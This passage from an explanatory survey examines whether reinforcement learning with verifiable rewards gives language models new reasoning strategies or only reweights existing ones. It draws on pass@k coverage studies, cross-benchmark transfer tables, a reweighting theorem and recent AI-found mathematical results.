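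Their standard for a correct trace may have been generous. In one of the two traces they print as correct, the base model has to find how many people own all four of certain items. It has the right formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73. The model had a usable strategy but could not carry it out reliably. Pass@k at large k hides the difference between having a strategy and executing it reliably, although reliable execution is a large part of what RLVR could teach.

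RLVR often fixes problems that the base model could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after training. With ordinary sampling, the base model was right 23.5% of the time and solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to answer format, and finds a modest gain in reasoning from longer training.

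Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by SFT on traces from a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new strategies, which this model learned by imitation.

### Longer training and narrower coverage

A month later, the ProRL team replied with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for much longer. They argued that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve, mainly in areas where the base model starts out weak. ProRL uses GRPO with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but regularly replaces that copy with the current model so that the model can keep changing.

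In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the team's eight members had also worked on ProRL. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%.

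Some of the 48 gains may be sampling luck, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts can solve it in one set of samples and not in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the net loss. ProRL was partly right about where gains occur, because 39 of the 48 were outside mathematics.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain the losses by interference between problems. When a model learns from an answer to problem A, the log-probability of a given solution to problem B changes by approximately

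learning rate × similarity × advantage

The similarity term measures how closely the parameter updates from the two answers align. If it is negative, rewarding a solution to A makes the solution to B less likely. Problems that the model often solves supply most of the rewarded answers, so training makes their solutions more likely and reduces the probability of solving the rest. In these experiments, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 updates. Coverage improved when Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems with a low success rate and added a term that preserved earlier behaviour.

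A model learns nothing from GRPO on problems it always fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore selected 20 problems near or just beyond each model's limit and used SFT on a teacher's solutions to them before GRPO. Across five models, three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. A small amount of help can thus extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new strategies may have come from the teacher.

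### Transfer and forgetting in two model families

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer, coverage and strategies in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on 18 benchmarks. The table gives scores on eight of these benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
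|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
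| WildJailbreak (safety) | 29.4 → 21.0 | 27.3 → 25.6 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 benchmarks and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Scores on planning, science and tool use moved in opposite directions in the two models. Both models trained on the same problems, so whether mathematics training transfers depends partly on the model.

A model can score lower after training without losing the skill being tested. In one ToolUse question, the untrained Qwen model makes a single correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model makes the same request, but then imitates further exchanges and repeats the request, so the scorer marks it wrong. The training had rewarded long worked answers, and the model no longer stopped after the correct request.

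SFT on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's score on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them. Both models scored exactly 0 on one of these benchmarks, HaluEval, which requires a yes-or-no answer, so part of the loss again came from failing to answer in the required format.

### Coverage at 1,024 attempts

Cheng and colleagues then gave the models 1,024 attempts at each question, with slightly different sampling settings. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move boxes to their targets.

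| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

These changes do not all deserve equal weight. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would also reach 100% given enough attempts. Each of Qwen's AIME changes comes from two questions. Of the two AIME 2024 questions it lost, the base model had answered one correctly in three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. Blind guessing would be right about once in that many attempts.

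The BoxNet result is much firmer because a complete plan is hard to guess. Gemma still solved all 16 problems that its base model had solved, and 14 more. On one of the new problems, it went from 0 to 749 successes in 1,024 attempts. Its pass@1 still fell, because it lost more correct attempts on the 16 old problems than it gained on the new ones.

There are also clear losses. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair directly would take about five billion steps. The base Qwen model solved the problem in 375 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After the model was trained on mathematics and 5,000 coding problems, none of its 1,024 programs finished in time.

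### Fewer strategies per question

To see whether the strategies themselves had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training. One language model described the main strategy of each response and grouped responses that shared a strategy, and another checked the results. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

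On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 responses. On another, the base model compared every pair of matches in all 16 responses, while the trained model used a binary search instead in 11 of its 16. Overall, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

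That 12.7% is an upper estimate of how often the strategy was new, since 16 responses can easily miss a rare one. Suppose the base model uses one strategy 80% of the time and four others 5% each. Its 16 responses would then contain 3.24 strategies on average, which matches the measured figure. Each rare strategy would have a 44% chance (0.95^16) of being absent from a given set of 16, so 8.8% of fresh responses from the same model would use a strategy absent from the first set. Cheng and colleagues do not report such a comparison of the base model with itself. Without it, the share of new strategies could be anywhere from zero to 12.7%.

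### A theorem about reweighting

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a simplified model that first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to write an answer. Training on some problems favours certain strategies on a new one. To find them, add up, for each strategy, the new problem's similarity to every training problem on which that strategy is valid. The strategies with the highest total survive, and the others fall to zero. The survivors keep their relative frequencies:

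new probability = base probability / total base probability of the survivors

Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new problem has a similarity of 0.6 to one training problem and 0.4 to another. A and B are valid on both, so each scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. C is valid only on the first and scores 0.6, so its probability falls to zero even though it worked on one of the training problems. A rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and B to 0.375. Whether this helps on the new problem depends on which strategies are valid there.

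| Valid strategies | Chance of a valid choice before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows both forgetting and lost coverage. Before training, 16 attempts would have a 97% chance of including C, but after training C would never appear, however many attempts were made.

Coverage can also grow without new strategies. At 1,024 attempts, it depends on how many questions have a success rate near 1 in 1,024. Suppose at least 10% of questions start with a success rate below 0.024%, and after training at most 2.5% have a rate at or below 0.36%. By the theorem, coverage then rises by more than 2.5 percentage points, even though every strategy was on the list from the start. Gemma's gain on BoxNet could have come about this way, since zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with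 a true success rate of up to about 0.29%.

The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The list of strategies is fixed, and the base model gives each a positive probability. This excludes the invention of a strategy.
- The model's internal description of each problem stays the same. This excludes learning to recognise that two problems are alike.
- The training problems have nothing in common in that description. This excludes the interference during training that Nguyen and colleagues measured.
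- Training follows the exact average reward. This excludes missing a rare strategy because no sample happened to use it.
- A vanishingly small penalty for drifting remains. Without it, only the most probable valid strategies survive.

The theorem shows that reweighting existing strategies could by itself produce transfer, forgetting, and both increases and decreases in coverage. It cannot show that reinforcement learning adds no strategies, because that is one of its assumptions.

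### Training that selects a policy

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a real model that behaves much like the one in the theorem. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B two ways of responding to school science questions. As "Alice", the model answers questions tagged "Distribution: A" and refuses those tagged "Distribution: B". As "Bob", it does the reverse. After SFT, the model chose each name about half the time.

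The team then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with tag A. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy with tag A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. On the same questions with tag B, accuracy fell from 40% to 0%. Training on tag B instead had the opposite effect. In a version with years as tags, the team trained first on 2025 and then on 2026. Each time, accuracy improved for the year used in training but stayed at 0% for 2027.

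Neither change reflects a change in the model's scientific knowledge. Training changed which policy the model expressed but left the policies themselves largely intact. The tags and names are artificial, and the researchers introduced the two policies deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a model's training score can rise while the model fails completely on the same questions under another label.

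Learning to select among existing strategies can also be useful. In another experiment in *Select and Improve*, some problems suited reasoning forwards and others suited reasoning backwards from the result. Models whose SFT examples contained only one of these strategies stopped improving at about 50% to 60% on longer problems. A model that had seen both chose between them at random at first, and reinforcement learning taught it which one suited which problem. The model learned no new strategy, but it learned a conditional rule for choosing between the two it had.

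### How far reweighting can go

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* that GRPO is a "conservative reweighting scheme". Their proof describes the model that best balances a reward of 0 or 1 against a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model. For each problem, this model's odds of a correct answer are e^(1/β) times the base model's, so a success rate of zero stays at zero. With β = 0.25, the factor is about 55, which raises a success rate of 10% to 86%, 0.1% to 5%, and one in a million to 55 in a million.

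The bound comes from the penalty, which many training runs omit. ProRL also loosens the bound by repeatedly replacing the reference copy. A second round from the new copy would raise the 5% to 75%. Training cannot raise a probability of zero, but this matters little in practice because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small.

Whether a strategy counts as new also depends on whether the unit is a single step or a whole solution. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step solution right half the time, it will write the whole solution about once in 10^30 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 99%, the model will succeed 37% of the time. Training has only reweighted familiar steps, but the solution could not in practice have been sampled from the base model. The string functions in Yuan and colleagues' study and the robot-sorting puzzles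 in Sun and colleagues' fit this description better than they fit a choice from a fixed list of strategies. The fixed list does describe Pang and Wang's puzzles well, because the model already knew how to derive the answers but had lapsed into guessing.

Pass@k would not be very informative about Guo and colleagues' configuration agent, because its GRPO tuning task has only 18 options and random guessing would find the best one within 64 attempts 97% of the time. It would be more useful to sample the untrained agent many times on the longest pretraining runs and count how often it correctly combines the trends in model size and data. If it sometimes does, training probably made the agent use an existing strategy more often.

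### Open problems as evidence

The strongest objection to a narrow reading of "reweighting" comes from mathematics and computer science. An internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of the algorithm presented in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026). 3-SAT asks whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The new algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time must grow exponentially with n and which many published results assumed.

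The model could not have recalled the finished solution because none existed yet, and much of the literature it could have read assumed that no such algorithm was possible. The result is also hard to attribute to a shortcut such as a favoured answer format.

It does not show which stage of training supplied the method. The model could have learned the component techniques from papers in pretraining, practised combining them in reinforcement learning, and found the right combination during the search itself. Large searches make the source especially hard to trace. According to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem before they solved it. If 10,000 independent attempts each had a 0.03% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. That is pass@k with a very large k and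 a reliable checker, and a rare strategy from pretraining could be enough. (The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is in dispute, so 3-SAT is the cleaner example.)

A direct test would compare the base model, the SFT version and the final version on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts. Only the developers can run it on their internal models. They would also have to use models whose training data ends before October 2026, because later training data may include the algorithm.
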